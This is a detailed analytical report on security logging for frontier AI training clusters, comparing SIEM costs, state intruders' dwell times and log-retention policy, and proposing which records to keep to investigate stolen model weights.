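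According to UnderDefense, customers can download Elastic's software and run it themselves for free, though the full enterprise subscription costs extra. The main expenses are people and servers.

A smaller company would need fewer engineers than OpenAI. Mike Orosz, the head of information security at the equipment maker Vertiv, says in a testimonial for Google that a traditional SIEM would take five to seven people in an environment of Vertiv's size. Google uses the quotation to sell its own product, so the number may be high. This calculation assumes that the operator would need six more engineers than with a hosted SIEM, at $500,000 a year each including overheads. It also assumes two log servers for each terabyte of daily volume, at $30,000 a year each including power and replacement. With six-to-one compression, two copies of 90 days of logs would take up 15 TB on each server.

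| Yearly cost with 90 days of searchable storage | Low case (1.6 TB a day) | High case (43 TB a day) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel, list price | $1.4 million | $33.6 million |
| Elastic, lowest published price | $0.1 million | $3.0 million |
| Own platform, assumed costs | $3.1 million | $5.6 million |

In general, building is cheaper when the daily volume in terabytes exceeds

*E* / (*p* − *s*),

where *E* is the yearly cost of the extra engineers, *p* is what a vendor charges per year for each terabyte of daily volume, and *s* is what the operator's own servers cost for the same terabyte. At $2.40 per gigabyte, Sentinel's *p* is $876,000. With *E* at $3 million and *s* at $60,000, building wins above 3.7 TB a day. If the operator negotiated half off Sentinel's price, the threshold would rise to about 8 TB. Against Elastic's lowest price, where *p* is about $70,000, it would be around 300 TB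 a day, and a small increase in server costs would mean that building never paid. The choice of vendor affects the answer more than any plausible error in the number of engineers.

If an AI company already runs a log platform for its researchers, *E* could be close to zero, and the platform would cost less than Sentinel's list price at almost any volume. But a platform built to diagnose crashed training jobs lacks most of a SIEM's functions. Google supplies more than 700 parsers and a library of ready-made alert rules, while a team that builds its own platform has to write whatever it needs. This is easier for a training cluster than for an ordinary office network, because thousands of the cluster's servers are nearly identical and produce the same few log formats. Controlling access is harder, because researchers need to read the platform's logs and some of them may have enough rights to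 delete the records of their own logins. An intruder who has stolen their accounts might be able to delete those records too.

#### Processor time on the training servers

Log collectors use processor time on the training servers whichever platform receives the logs. OpenAI's main collector, Fluent Bit, used to check the size of a log file every time another program wrote to it. OpenAI made it check at intervals instead, as often as once a second for the busiest sources. This halved the collector's processor use and freed 30,000 cores, so it presumably still uses about 30,000.

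That is 3.3 cores per terabyte of daily volume, based on 9 PB a day. At that rate, the reference cluster's high case would need about 140 cores, or about one in 11,000 of its cores if each server has 128. The estimate is rough because OpenAI's collectors also sample the logs and may read much more than 9 PB a day. It also leaves out the work of recording each new process or connection.

The average may understate the harm to training, because a collector that delays one server can hold up every other server in the same job. At $2 per GPU-hour, a 0.1% slowdown would cost the reference cluster $1.75 million a year, more than Sentinel's list price for the low case. An operator should therefore measure the effect on training speed before turning on process recording everywhere. The result should influence what the servers record, but it gives little reason to prefer building to buying.

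#### Splitting the logs between the two

Many operators will probably split their logs between a SIEM and their own platform. Forrester's *Drowning In Security Data Costs?* describes security teams that put a routing tool in front of the SIEM and send part of the data to cheaper storage. In the reference cluster's high case, sending only the system and login logs (440 GB a day) to Sentinel would cost about $416,000 a year. The process, flow and storage records would go to the operator's own platform. Sentinel's alert rules could still catch a strange login, but they would miss a strange process unless the operator also ran rules on its own platform and forwarded the results to Sentinel.

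## How long state intruders stay before they are found

Most of the prices so far are for 90 days of searchable storage. Whether 90 days is long enough depends on dwell time, which is how long an intruder stays before being found. Published figures range from two weeks to five years or more, largely because some cover criminals who want money and others cover spies.

### Criminals and spies

The most widely quoted figures come from Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). It covers the break-ins that Mandiant, Google's incident response business, investigated in 2025. The median dwell time over all cases was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both in espionage cases and in cases involving North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies under false identities.

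The overall median could mislead an AI company into thinking 30 days of logs is generous, because it includes many cases that were short because the criminals ended them. A ransomware gang has to reveal itself to demand payment, and in 44% of ransomware cases the victim first heard of the break-in from the attackers. A spy who has copied a checkpoint has no reason to reveal the break-in, so the median may understate how long spies go undetected.

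The overall median is also a poor measure of how long spies stay. Espionage groups made up 16% of the attacker groups Mandiant tracked in 2025. If 16% of cases were also espionage, and all of them lasted longer than the median of 14 days, making each one ten times longer would not change the median.

Mandiant has given two explanations for the rise in the median from 11 days to 14. Kutscher (2026), the head of its consulting arm, says in the summary *M-Trends 2026* that the rise probably reflects attackers' growing sophistication. The full report attributes it to the number of espionage and North Korean cases. Espionage groups' share doubled from 8% in 2024, which could have raised the median even if no group had become harder to detect.

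For a company worried about state theft, the more relevant median is the 122 days for espionage cases, which makes a 90-day retention period too short. At least half of those cases lasted 122 days or longer, so 90 days of logs would not have included the day of entry.

### The BRICKSTORM campaign

Some intrusions last much longer than 122 days. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes a campaign in which intruders stayed undetected for 393 days on average. They used BRICKSTORM, a backdoor, which is a program that gives an intruder lasting remote access to a machine. Mandiant had been investigating the campaign since March 2025 at American law firms, software companies and outsourcing businesses. The paper attributes it to a group that Google calls UNC5221 and to closely related groups, all with suspected links to China.

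The intruders stayed hidden mainly by choosing machines that nobody was monitoring. Many companies monitor their laptops and servers with endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which records what programs do and looks for suspicious behaviour. The intruders installed BRICKSTORM on network appliances, such as remote-access gateways, and on VMware servers that run virtual machines. These systems generally can't run EDR. Companies often have no complete list of their appliances and often leave them out of central logging, so a longer retention period would not have helped where logs were never collected.

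The intruders moved from the appliances to vCenter, the program that manages VMware's virtual machines, using valid passwords they had probably captured on the way. In at least two cases they cloned virtual servers that held passwords or other secrets. They could read files from the clone's disk without switching the clone on, so its security software never ran. In one example that Yoder and colleagues published, the intruder cloned a domain controller, the server that holds an organisation's accounts and passwords, and deleted the clone 28 minutes after starting. vCenter's log recorded all of this in five lines, which cost almost nothing to keep. A company that had deleted those lines might never learn that someone had taken its password database.

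The thefts looked like ordinary work. In several cases the intruders logged in to the web page of the company's internal code store with legitimate credentials and downloaded whole repositories as ZIP files. Charles Carmakal, Mandiant's chief technology officer, told SecurityWeek that he believes the intruders study stolen source code for flaws they can use against the software's customers (*Chinese Hackers Lurked Nearly 400 Days in Networks With Stealthy BrickStorm Malware*). The campaign is a much better comparison for the theft of model weights than ransomware is, because in both the target is a valuable set of files that hundreds of employees may open legitimately.

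Mandiant often couldn't work out how the intruders had got in. Yoder and colleagues say the average stay of 393 days was, in many cases, longer than the victim kept its logs, so the evidence of the first intrusion was gone. In at least one case, Mandiant did find the entry point, a zero-day vulnerability (a flaw for which the manufacturer has no fix yet).

Besides expired logs, investigators faced scripts that the intruders had run to hide how they had entered. The intruders also created a local account on vCenter to install the BRICKSTORM backdoor, then deleted the account. In several cases they removed the backdoor too, and investigators found it only in old backups. Keeping logs longer would therefore not have been enough on its own to solve every case, though it would have given operators a much better chance in those it did not solve outright.

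Threat hunting with a published list of one victim's addresses would not have helped another victim of this campaign, because Mandiant never saw the intruders use the same control server or the same copy of the malware against two victims. Analysts had to look for odd behaviour, such as an appliance that logged in to a Windows server or connected to an internet address that didn't belong to its manufacturer. Flow records and login records can both reveal this. The search may have to cover the whole intrusion, since an appliance may make only a few such connections. For one kind of mailbox record, Yoder and colleagues advise fetching the last year of data, or as much as the company still has.

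Discovery may not end an intrusion. After one victim had begun its investigation, the intruders installed a copy of BRICKSTORM with a timer that kept it silent until a date months later.

### Four more intrusions

The dates in the other state intrusions below are less precise than a single average suggests, because the estimated length of each intrusion depends on the earliest trace investigators happened to find or on accounts from people close to the investigation.

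| Victim | Earliest known date | Latest date | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | January or September 2019 | Discovery on 12 December 2020 | About 23 or 15 months |
| Organisation that CISA assisted | 11 April 2024 | Access until at least 3 September 2025 | At least 510 days |
| F5 | Late 2023 | Discovery on 9 August 2025 | About 19 to 22 months |
| Some victims of Volt Typhoon | Not published | Not published | At least five years |

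State intruders hid malicious code in Orion, a network management program made by SolarWinds, and the company passed the code on to its customers. The security company FireEye raised the alarm on 12 December 2020, according to SolarWinds' *Findings From Our Ongoing Investigations* (2021). An earlier timeline from SolarWinds began in September 2019, with the first suspicious activity the company had found when it published the timeline. In February 2021 SolarWinds said that the intruders had entered before October 2019, when they tested their ability to alter Orion, but that it still didn't know the exact date. It blamed the intruders' removal of evidence and the volume of data it had to analyse.

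In May 2021 SolarWinds moved the start of the intrusion eight months earlier. Dark Reading's *SolarWinds CEO* (2021) reported that investigators had found signs of the intruders probing the network in January 2019. These older records extended the apparent length of the intrusion from about 15 months to 23. The intruders may have probed the network for some time before entering it, so the true dwell time may lie between those figures.

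CISA's *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), written with the US National Security Agency and Canada's cyber security centre, includes a case with much better dates. On 11 April 2024, intruders used a web shell (a small program that runs an attacker's commands) on one of the victim's web servers. They reached a domain controller the same day and another, deeper in the network, the next day. They then moved to vCenter and installed BRICKSTORM. They still had access on 3 September 2025.

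The 510 days between those dates are a minimum, because the web shell was already on the server on 11 April. The incident data didn't show when it had been installed or how the intruders had first got into the server. Records from the first days matter in this case because the intruders copied the password databases of two domain controllers within two days. If the victim had kept only its most recent 90 days of records, investigators looking in September 2025 would have missed this. Some evidence from April 2024 must have survived, or CISA could not have reconstructed the intruders' route.

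F5 makes equipment that directs and filters network traffic for most of the largest American companies. It said in a regulatory filing that it learned on 9 August 2025 that state hackers were in its systems. The hackers took source code and information about flaws that F5 had not yet disclosed. When they got in is less certain. Claims Journal (2025) reported that the break-in began in late 2023, citing unnamed people whom F5 had briefed. F5 declined to comment.

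One of those people also said that the hackers had gone almost completely quiet for more than a year, a tactic intruders use against companies that delete expensive logs after about twelve months. If that account is right, the hackers chose how long to wait partly based on how long victims typically pay to keep logs. A single anonymous source is weak evidence of motive, but the tactic takes little effort and an intruder would have good reason to use it.

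Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, has stayed longest. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (February 2024) described signs that the group had kept access to some victims for at least five years. The group returns to the same victims to steal fresh passwords. In one case it probably copied the password database from three domain controllers over four years. It also deletes selected log entries, and it may have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours so that its logins would look normal.

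According to CISA, Volt Typhoon wants to be in position to disrupt power, water and communications during a crisis, so it has to stay. Someone stealing a model could copy a checkpoint and leave. Dwell time would still continue until someone detected the intrusion, and the thief would create no new evidence after leaving. A state that wanted each new model as the company trained it would also have a reason to keep its access.

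### What the averages hide

The 122-day figure is a median, while the 393-day figure is a mean, which a few very long intrusions can pull far above the typical case. This probably explains only part of the gap. Under the exponential distribution used below, a mean of 393 days corresponds to a median of 272, still more than twice 122. The BRICKSTORM intruders were probably also harder to detect than most spies. A company whose models would justify a state's best efforts should therefore give more weight to the 393-day figure than to the median for all espionage.

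An operator can't work out from the mean alone how many intrusions a given retention period would cover. Suppose Mandiant had investigated ten cases. If nine had lasted 234 days and one had lasted five years, the mean would be 393 days, and a year of logs would go back far enough to include the intruder's entry in nine of the ten. If all ten had lasted 393 days, the mean would be the same, but a year of logs would not include the entry in any of them.

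Another problem is that investigators can only count intrusions that somebody has detected. An intrusion that began in January 2025 and that nobody notices until 2028 is missing from the figures for 2025, as is any that nobody ever notices. Dwell times are especially likely to look short for new campaigns, because a group that began its attacks two years ago cannot yet have stayed in any victim's network for three years, however well it hides.

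Detection methods can also distort the average in the other direction. Mandiant has released a program that scans appliances for BRICKSTORM. When many companies run such a scan at once, long intrusions are more likely than short ones to be in progress, which raises the average. The scan also ends those intrusions sooner, which lowers it. If dwell times are exponentially distributed, the two effects cancel exactly. Otherwise they may not, so the size and direction of the error are unclear.

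Expired logs create a bias whose direction is much clearer. Suppose that investigators have nothing but logs and that the logs go back *R* days from the discovery. If the intruder arrived before that, the oldest trace will be at most *R* days old, and investigators can easily mistake it for the entry. For a true dwell time *D*, the measured dwell time is then at most

min(*D*, *R*).

If true dwell times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 393 days, investigators would measure an average of at most 238 days with a year of logs, and at most 80 days with 90 days of logs. A company that kept 90 days of logs might therefore conclude from its own past incidents that 90 days was enough.

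Mandiant can't have calculated its average from logs alone, because the average was longer than many victims kept their logs. Its investigators presumably dated some break-ins from backups, files on disk and other traces. Yoder and colleagues mention a Windows record of user access that often goes back much further than the usual event logs. But these sources have gaps too, and Mandiant has seen intruders falsify the dates on files. The true average for the campaign is probably higher than 393 days, though nobody can say by how much.

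The cases also overlap, so there are fewer independent public examples of long state intrusions than there are published reports. F5's intruders used BRICKSTORM, according to Claims Journal, and F5 hired Mandiant to help investigate, so the break-in may be included in the 393-day average. CISA's case involved the same malware.

### From dwell time to a retention period

As in the earlier example of the stolen key, the record of an intruder's entry survives only if the retention period covers both the dwell time and *h*, the number of days it takes to stop automatic deletion after the discovery:

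*R* ≥ *D* + *h*.

An operator can't know *D* in advance, so it has to estimate the coverage, which is the probability that *D* is no greater than *R* − *h*. This requires a distribution of dwell times, and the true distribution for state intrusions is unknown.

The exponential distribution is a simple place to start. It assumes that an undetected intruder has the same chance of being caught every day, however long it has already been inside. If the mean dwell time is *μ*, the coverage is

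1 − e<sup>−(*R* − *h*)/*μ*</sup>.

The table gives coverage for four retention periods, with *h* set to zero. In the column with a median of 122 days, *μ* is 176. The last column keeps the mean at 393 days but uses a lognormal distribution in which about two thirds of intrusions last between 210 and 572 days.

| Retention period | Exponential, mean 393 days | Exponential, median 122 days | Lognormal, mean 393 days |
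|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 20% | 40% | Under 1% |
| 180 days | 37% | 64% | 9% |
| 365 days | 60% | 87% | 54% |
| 30 months | 90% | 99% | 97% |

In every version, keeping logs for 90 days would miss the entry in at least 60% of cases. Keeping them for a year, the minimum in Vought's 2026 memorandum to US agencies, works reasonably well against typical espionage but would miss the entry in about 40% of intrusions if the mean stay is 393 days. Keeping them for 30 months would capture the entry in at least 90% of cases in every version.

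These percentages could be badly wrong, because they depend on how many intrusions are very long, and that is where the data are thinnest. Without any assumption about the shape of the distribution, a mean of 393 days guarantees much lower coverage. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction 393/*R* of intrusions can last *R* days or longer. The guaranteed coverage is therefore only 57% with 30 months of logs, and reaching 90% would take nearly eleven years of logs.

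If the time intruders stay before they are found is exponentially distributed with a mean of 393 days, each additional 272 days of retention halves the share of intrusions whose entry the operator misses. Raising coverage from 90% to 95% therefore takes as many extra days as raising it from zero to 50%. Each extra day of retention adds roughly the same storage cost but less coverage than the day before.

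Delays in stopping deletion matter most when retention is short. If *h* is 30 days, coverage with 90 days of logs falls from 20% to 14%, a loss of more than a quarter. With a year of logs, it falls from 60% to 57%. An operator can reduce *h* at almost no cost by deciding beforehand who may suspend deletion and making sure that person can do it at night.

If the logs don't go back to the day of entry, investigators can still see what the intruder did recently and perhaps remove the intruder. But they may not know whether the route the intruder used is still open or what was taken in the earlier months. Mandiant warns that a company that can't prove the limits of an intrusion may have to assume and disclose the worst. An AI company in that position might have to assume that the intruder stole every model it could have reached.

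The coverage calculation also assumes that intruders don't react to the retention period. The intruders at F5 may have reacted to it, and Volt Typhoon searches its victims' event logs and copies parts of them. An intruder who learned that a cluster deleted its logs after a year could wait a year before copying anything, and a patient enough intruder could outwait any fixed retention period.

Waiting is risky for the intruder, though, because the company may eventually replace the stolen key or rebuild the server that contains the backdoor. Even if the records of the entry had expired, those of the theft would be recent. If the company kept logs for 30 months instead of 12, the intruder would have to keep its access for another 18 months before the record of its entry expired.

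## How cost shortens retention

Until May 2026, US federal agencies had to keep almost all their security logs for 30 months. In all three columns of the table above, 30 months is long enough to preserve the record of an intruder's entry in at least 90% of cases. That May, the White House's budget office cut the minimum to a year, citing cost.

### The federal cut from 30 months to 12

The 30-month rule dates from August 2021, eight months after the discovery of the SolarWinds intrusion. In memorandum M-21-31, *Improving the Federal Government’s Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents*, Young (2021) told agencies to keep logs searchable for 12 months and retrievable for another 18. There were a few exceptions, including full recordings of network traffic, which agencies had to keep for only 72 hours. The memorandum cites SolarWinds as a reason for better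 logging but doesn't explain why Young chose 30 months.

Vought rescinded the old memo on 22 May 2026. His replacement, M-26-14, requires logs to stay searchable for at least six months and retrievable for at least a year. He credits the old memo with some improvements but objects to "the retention of vast quantities of logging data without clear utility", which he says "proved neither operationally feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies".

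Vought also warns that automation and AI can help attackers keep their access undetected for "a substantial period of time". He doesn't estimate how long that is, or explain why a year of logs would be enough. He bases his argument for keeping fewer logs on practicality and money.

A year of log retention is three times the median intruder stay in the espionage cases that Mandiant investigated in 2025, but 28 days shorter than the average stay in the BRICKSTORM campaign. A year of logs would not reach back to the earliest known activity at SolarWinds, F5 or the organisation that CISA assisted, but 30 months of logs would in all three cases. If stays are exponentially distributed with the BRICKSTORM mean of 393 days, cutting retention from 30 months to a year raises the share of intrusions whose entry an agency misses from 10% to 40%.

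The new minimum is also public, so an intruder in a federal network can now estimate how long to wait for the record of its entry to expire.

Agencies can meet every deadline in Vought's memo with less searchable storage than the stated minimum. The memo grades each system on a scale from 0 to 4 and sets deadlines for Levels 1 to 3, counted from the day CISA publishes the accompanying technical guidance. Level 3, due after 320 days, requires only three months of searchable logs. An appendix requires six months of every agency, but the scale doesn't include that requirement until Level 4, which has no deadline. This may be a drafting error, but an agency short of money has an obvious reason to aim for Level 3 instead of Level 4.

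Vought's retention periods are minimums, as Young's 30 months was, so the cut is as large as the difference between them. Agencies may still keep logs for longer, other records rules may require them to, and Vought asks CISA to recommend practices that go further.

When storage costs money, a minimum retention period can easily become the actual one. Cloud.gov, a government platform that hosts agencies' applications, used to keep logs for 12 months in active storage and 18 in cold storage, according to its page *M-21-31 compliance*. Under its current *Retention policy*, which cites the new memo, logs are searchable for six months and retrievable for 12. Cloud.gov is only one platform, but its retention periods matched the minimums in both memos exactly.

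### What agencies said they couldn't afford

The best argument for the change is that few agencies had met the old standard. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined 23 civilian agencies. GAO's *Federal Agencies Made Progress, but Need to Fully Implement Incident Response Requirements* (2023) found that 20 had missed the August 2023 deadline for meeting all of Young's requirements. Seventeen were still on the lowest tier two years after the memo. A year of logs that agencies actually keep could be more useful than a 30-month requirement they don't meet.

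Officials at 17 agencies told GAO about problems with funding or resources, and 17 agencies said they needed more storage. One official estimated that full compliance would take more than nine years without extra money for contractors. Another thought the team responsible would have to triple in size. These answers are more useful than a logging company's survey would be, because GAO doesn't sell logging products. But the officials were explaining a missed deadline and had good reason to blame their budgets.

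The audit also doesn't measure retention, because an agency could miss a tier over encryption, clock formats or missing log sources. Scoring was all or nothing, so one agency that had met 98% of the requirements for the first tier was still rated at the lowest level.

GAO's most detailed example suggests that the range of logs was a bigger problem than the retention period. One agency collected a little over 7 TB a day and kept it for a year, but said it would have to collect 70 TB a day to comply. The table shows how much data it would have to store in each case.

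| Daily volume | Kept for 12 months | Kept for 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 TB | 2.6 PB | 6.4 PB |
| 70 TB | 26 PB | 64 PB |

Full compliance would multiply the agency's stored data by 25, because the agency would collect ten times as much log data and keep it 2.5 times as long. The extra logs would also increase the cost of ingest, which the retention period doesn't affect. At Microsoft Sentinel's list prices, sending 7 TB a day to the SIEM would cost $5.9 million a year, and sending 70 TB would cost $52.4 million. The agency's real prices are unknown, and it might not send everything to a SIEM. But GAO suggests that agencies may need more storage to record finer detail and events they hadn't recorded before, and doesn't mention the 30-month retention period as a cause.

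Some of the required logs look hard to justify. Young ranked log types by how useful they are for detecting threats, but the ranking mainly determined which ones an agency had to deal with first. Cloud billing data and records of devices moving between Wi-Fi access points were in the top group and had to be kept for 30 months, as long as records of administrators changing accounts. Splunk describes agencies burdened by large volumes of logs that often had little to do with defending their networks. Elastic's *From M-21-31 to M-26-14* mentions complaints about high storage costs. Both companies sell to these agencies and have reason to welcome the new policy, but they also earn more when customers log more, so their admissions are somewhat credible.

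Vought could have dealt with most of this by shortening the list of logs. He did replace Young's long catalogue with eleven things that logs must allow an agency to do, such as tracing how an attacker got in, but he also cut the retention period for all logs. Cost is a good reason to stop keeping billing data. It is a much weaker reason to delete login records after a year, because they are a small part of the total in the reference cluster and probably in most agencies, so keeping them for 30 months would have cost relatively little.

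GAO drew the opposite conclusion from the same failures. It told 19 agencies to implement the old requirements in full, and warned that until they did, they might lack the information to detect and investigate attacks. But it didn't test whether investigators needed 30 months of logs. FedScoop's *OMB swaps Biden-era cyber memo for new prioritized logging tactic* reported that GAO's recommendations still appeared to be open when Vought withdrew the requirements.

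The main public criticism of the new memo was about its timing. Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, worked on cyber policy in the Biden White House. He told CyberScoop, in *White House charts new course for federal agencies and cybersecurity logging*, that Vought should have waited until CISA's guidance was ready. He argued that Vought gave agencies a reason not to budget for logging for six months or more by rescinding the old rules at once. His point about money is fair, since an agency that skips a budget cycle may take another year to recover, but it isn't an objection to the 12 months.

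### Vendors' prices and included periods

A private AI company doesn't have to follow either memo. Its retention period may be whatever its SIEM vendor includes in the price, which is 90 days with Microsoft Sentinel and 12 months with Google's SIEM. Two companies that face the same intruders could therefore keep logs for very different periods without ever discussing retention. Some customers pay for longer retention, so the included period doesn't prove how long companies keep their logs.

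Vendors that charge for each month of storage create a more direct incentive to shorten retention. The next table applies Elastic's lowest published prices to the reference cluster's high case of 43 TB a day, assuming every log is kept at the same storage price.

| Retention period | Ingest, per year | Storage, per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | $1.7 million | $0.9 million | $2.6 million |
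| 12 months | $1.7 million | $3.6 million | $5.3 million |
| 30 months | $1.7 million | $9.0 million | $10.7 million |

Moving older logs to cheaper storage would reduce the cost of longer retention. But in this example, a manager who has to halve a $10.7 million logging bill can do it by cutting retention from 30 months to 12. Nobody has to rewrite a collector, every alert still works, and the loss becomes apparent only if someone has to investigate an old intrusion. Reducing the number of logs takes much more work because engineers have to decide which ones matter.

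McDirmid (2024), in *How we Built a 19 PiB Logging Platform with ClickHouse*, explains that the database company ClickHouse originally sent its cloud service's logs to Datadog, which sells monitoring software. By 2024 the service was producing 10.17 trillion log lines a month. At Datadog's list prices of $2.50 per million lines and $0.10 per gigabyte, with 30 days of retention, the bill would have been $26 million a month.

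To control its bill, ClickHouse considered keeping logs for only seven days or sampling them heavily. Its engineers needed six months of logs, because when they find a bug in the database, they have to search the logs of every customer's cluster for signs of it. McDirmid doesn't give a price for keeping logs for six months at Datadog, and writes that the company never considered it.

The company instead built its own platform in under three months, with the equivalent of one and a half full-time engineers. Compression shrinks the logs to about a seventeenth of their size. The platform keeps the database servers' logs for the full six months, but it keeps logs from Keeper, the program that coordinates those servers, for only a week. Keeper logs make up about half of the traffic. McDirmid doesn't say whether the company limits them to a week because engineers have no use for older ones or because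 it still wanted to save money.

McDirmid has an interest in this story, since ClickHouse sells the database that replaced Datadog. The $26 million a month is a projection from list prices, and a customer of that size would surely have negotiated a discount. These are also engineering logs rather than security logs. But the arithmetic is right, and even with 90% off, the bill would have been $31 million a year for a sixth of the retention the engineers needed. At that price, it is easy to believe that keeping logs for only seven days was a serious option.

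How long a company can afford to keep its logs therefore depends a lot on its logging platform. ClickHouse could avoid Datadog's prices because it employs database engineers and makes a suitable database. A frontier AI company could probably do the same, but a smaller one might have to accept seven days of retention.

### The stolen Microsoft key

The federal cut is well documented as a cost decision, but no investigation is yet publicly known to have failed because of it. In the intrusion known as Storm-0558, after Microsoft's name for the hackers, expired logs clearly hurt the investigation, but nobody outside Microsoft knows why the company hadn't kept them.

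In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador in Beijing. The *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that examined major incidents, reports that they had a signing key Microsoft had created in 2016. The key let them forge tokens, the digital passes that show a mail server that a user has already logged in. Because of a second flaw, it worked on essentially any account in Microsoft's hosted email service.

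According to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (September 2023), a signing system crashed in April 2021 and saved a copy of its memory, which accidentally included the key. Staff moved the file to a less protected network for debugging, and the hackers later took over an engineer's account that had access to it. Microsoft called this the most probable route for the theft, but admitted that "due to log retention policies" it had no logs with specific evidence that the hackers had copied the key.

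In March 2024 Microsoft corrected even that account, saying that it had never found a crash file containing the key. It still considered a mistake of this general kind the leading hypothesis. The Board reported that Microsoft didn't know how or when the hackers had obtained the key.

Without the logs, Microsoft had to work through 46 hypotheses. One was that an insider had stolen the key while Microsoft was creating it, and another was that the hackers had a quantum computer that could break the encryption. Microsoft assigned teams to each one to try to prove how the theft had happened, that it could no longer happen in the same way, and that the company would notice if it did. An AI company that found its model's weights for sale, with no record of who had copied them, might have to do much the same.

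Longer retention would have helped if Microsoft's explanation from September 2023 is roughly right. Microsoft discovered the forged tokens on 26 June 2023, about 26 months after the crash. Keeping logs for 30 months would have covered the crash and everything after it, whereas 12 months of logs might have missed the theft. If an insider took the key in 2016, Microsoft would have needed seven years of logs. Wiz's *Storm-0558 Update* calls the gap in the logs understandable because the activity might have stretched over two years.

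Microsoft hasn't said how long it kept the relevant logs or why it deleted them. It may have wanted to save money or limit how much personal data it held, or nobody may have reviewed an old setting for years. SecurityWeek linked the admission to criticism of Microsoft for charging customers extra for logs they need in an investigation, but those charges aren't evidence of why Microsoft deleted its own records. Yoder and colleagues also don't say why the BRICKSTORM victims whose logs had expired had kept so little.

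A second gap concerns the mailboxes. The State Department noticed the intrusion on 15 June 2023, and the logs showed that it had begun by 15 May. But Help Net Security's *A “cascade” of errors let Chinese hackers into US government inboxes* (2024) points out that the logs covered only the last 30 days, so the hackers could have been reading email for longer. The intrusion appeared to last about as long as the period the logs covered, which is the bias described in the previous section. There is also no public explanation for the 30-day limit.

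Price determined which customers could see the intrusion. The State Department caught it with an alert rule its own staff had written, called "Big Yellow Taxi", which used a log of every time someone opened items in a mailbox. Microsoft made that log available only to customers with a premium licence, which the State Department happened to have. An organisation with a cheaper licence would have had no such log to search, whatever its retention period. Microsoft hadn't noticed the theft of its key and learned of the intrusion from the State Department.

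The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud companies provide a basic standard of security logs by default, at no extra charge. By then Microsoft had begun to change its policy for the government. Federal News Network reports that in 2024 Microsoft and CISA tested free access to the more detailed logs with a handful of agencies, and later extended it to all agencies.

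## Choosing which logs to keep in full

The State Department detected the Storm-0558 hackers using a log of every mailbox item opened. An AI company that can't afford to send all its logs to a SIEM needs to know which ones would reveal the theft of a checkpoint. Olegård and Axelsson (2024), in *When is logging sufficient?*, point out that researchers have mostly studied how to filter existing logs instead of asking what a log should contain to help an investigation. A company can avoid this mistake by first listing the questions investigators would need to answer, then identifying the records that would answer them.

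### From questions to records

After a theft of model weights, investigators would have at least six questions.

| Question | Records that answer it | Fields to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Who logged in? | Logins | Time, account, source address, key, server, success or failure |
| Who gained new rights? | Changes to accounts and permissions | Time, who made the change, account affected, old and new rights |
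| What ran, and for whom? | Process and scheduler records | Time, full command, account, parent process, job number |
| Who read which checkpoint? | Storage access | Time, file path, account, job number, server, bytes read |
| Where did the data go? | Flow records | Both addresses, ports, start and end times, bytes in each direction |
| Did anyone tamper with the logs? | Changes to collectors and logging settings | Time, account, server, old and new setting |

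Each record also needs to share a field with the next one. If all training jobs read from storage through one shared account, the storage log would show only that this account had read the checkpoint, and investigators would need the job number to find the engineer whose job it was. Olegård and Axelsson blame this kind of difficulty on logs not designed for security.

The operator can then sort each log source with two tests. If an analyst would act on an alert from the source the same day, its logs belong in the SIEM. If not, but the logs help answer one of the six questions, they go only to cheap storage. The security team discards the rest, although engineers may keep their own copies for as long as they need them.

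Cheap storage also holds an unmodified copy of every log in the SIEM. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends sending all logs to that storage first, then pulling only the necessary ones into the SIEM.

The next table applies the two tests to the reference cluster's high case.

| Source | TB a day | Destination |
|---|---|---|
| System and login logs from GPU servers | 0.44 | SIEM |
| Process records and configuration changes from 100 access, management and storage servers | 0.65 (assumed) | SIEM |
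| Job scheduler | 0.06 at most | SIEM |
| Reads of checkpoints | 0.002 | SIEM |
| Flow records, firewall decisions and name lookups at the cluster's border | 0.2 (assumed) | SIEM |
| Logins and configuration changes on switches and other appliances | Under 0.01 (assumed) | SIEM |
| Process records from GPU servers | 27 | Cheap storage |
| Flow records inside the cluster | 10.8 | Cheap storage |
| All other storage access | 5.2 | Cheap storage |
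| Byte counters from network switches | 0.03 (assumed) | Cheap storage |
| GPU and server metrics | 13.6 | Discard |
| Training programs' text logs | 1.8 or more | Discard |
| Traces of data exchanges between GPUs | 30 | Discard |

The SIEM would take in about 1.4 TB a day instead of 43 TB. At Microsoft Sentinel's list prices, that would cost about $1.2 million a year instead of $33.6 million. The lower volume is also normal for a SIEM, since the Australian Signals Directorate suggests planning for 1 to 2.5 TB a day in an organisation with more than 5,000 staff. Cheap storage would take in about 44 TB a day, including copies of the logs sent to the SIEM.

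Reads of checkpoints are probably the most valuable records in the table, and they take up almost no space. If one job fills the cluster and restarts 48 times a day, and each of its 100,000 processes reads one checkpoint file per restart, the storage system writes 4.8 million records a day, or about 2 GB. The operator can therefore log every checkpoint read in full, however it logs reads of training data. The rule should also cover renaming, because an intruder could otherwise move a checkpoint out of the watched directory before reading it.

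Engineers collect the switches' byte counters to find overloaded links. The counters don't identify a user or a file, but an intruder on a GPU server doesn't control the switches, and the counters include traffic that bypasses the server's kernel. A stolen checkpoint of a terabyte or more might stand out on a link that leads out of the cluster, but normal training traffic would hide it on a link between two GPU servers.

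The hardest decision is about process records from GPU servers, which take up 27 TB a day, or 81 TB with full commands. Few would justify an alert, but they are the main evidence of what an intruder ran on those servers. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a similar problem with logs from PowerShell, a Windows command tool. These logs are important in investigations but too bulky for many SIEMs, so organisations commonly send them to a separate store.

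The same guide suggests, as a starting point, keeping administrative and security records for a year and "informational logs", which give context to other events, for 90 days. Process and flow records need the longer period because investigators would use them to answer two of the six questions about a theft of weights. They could easily be classed as informational because they rarely trigger alerts.

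### Where the official ranking fits badly

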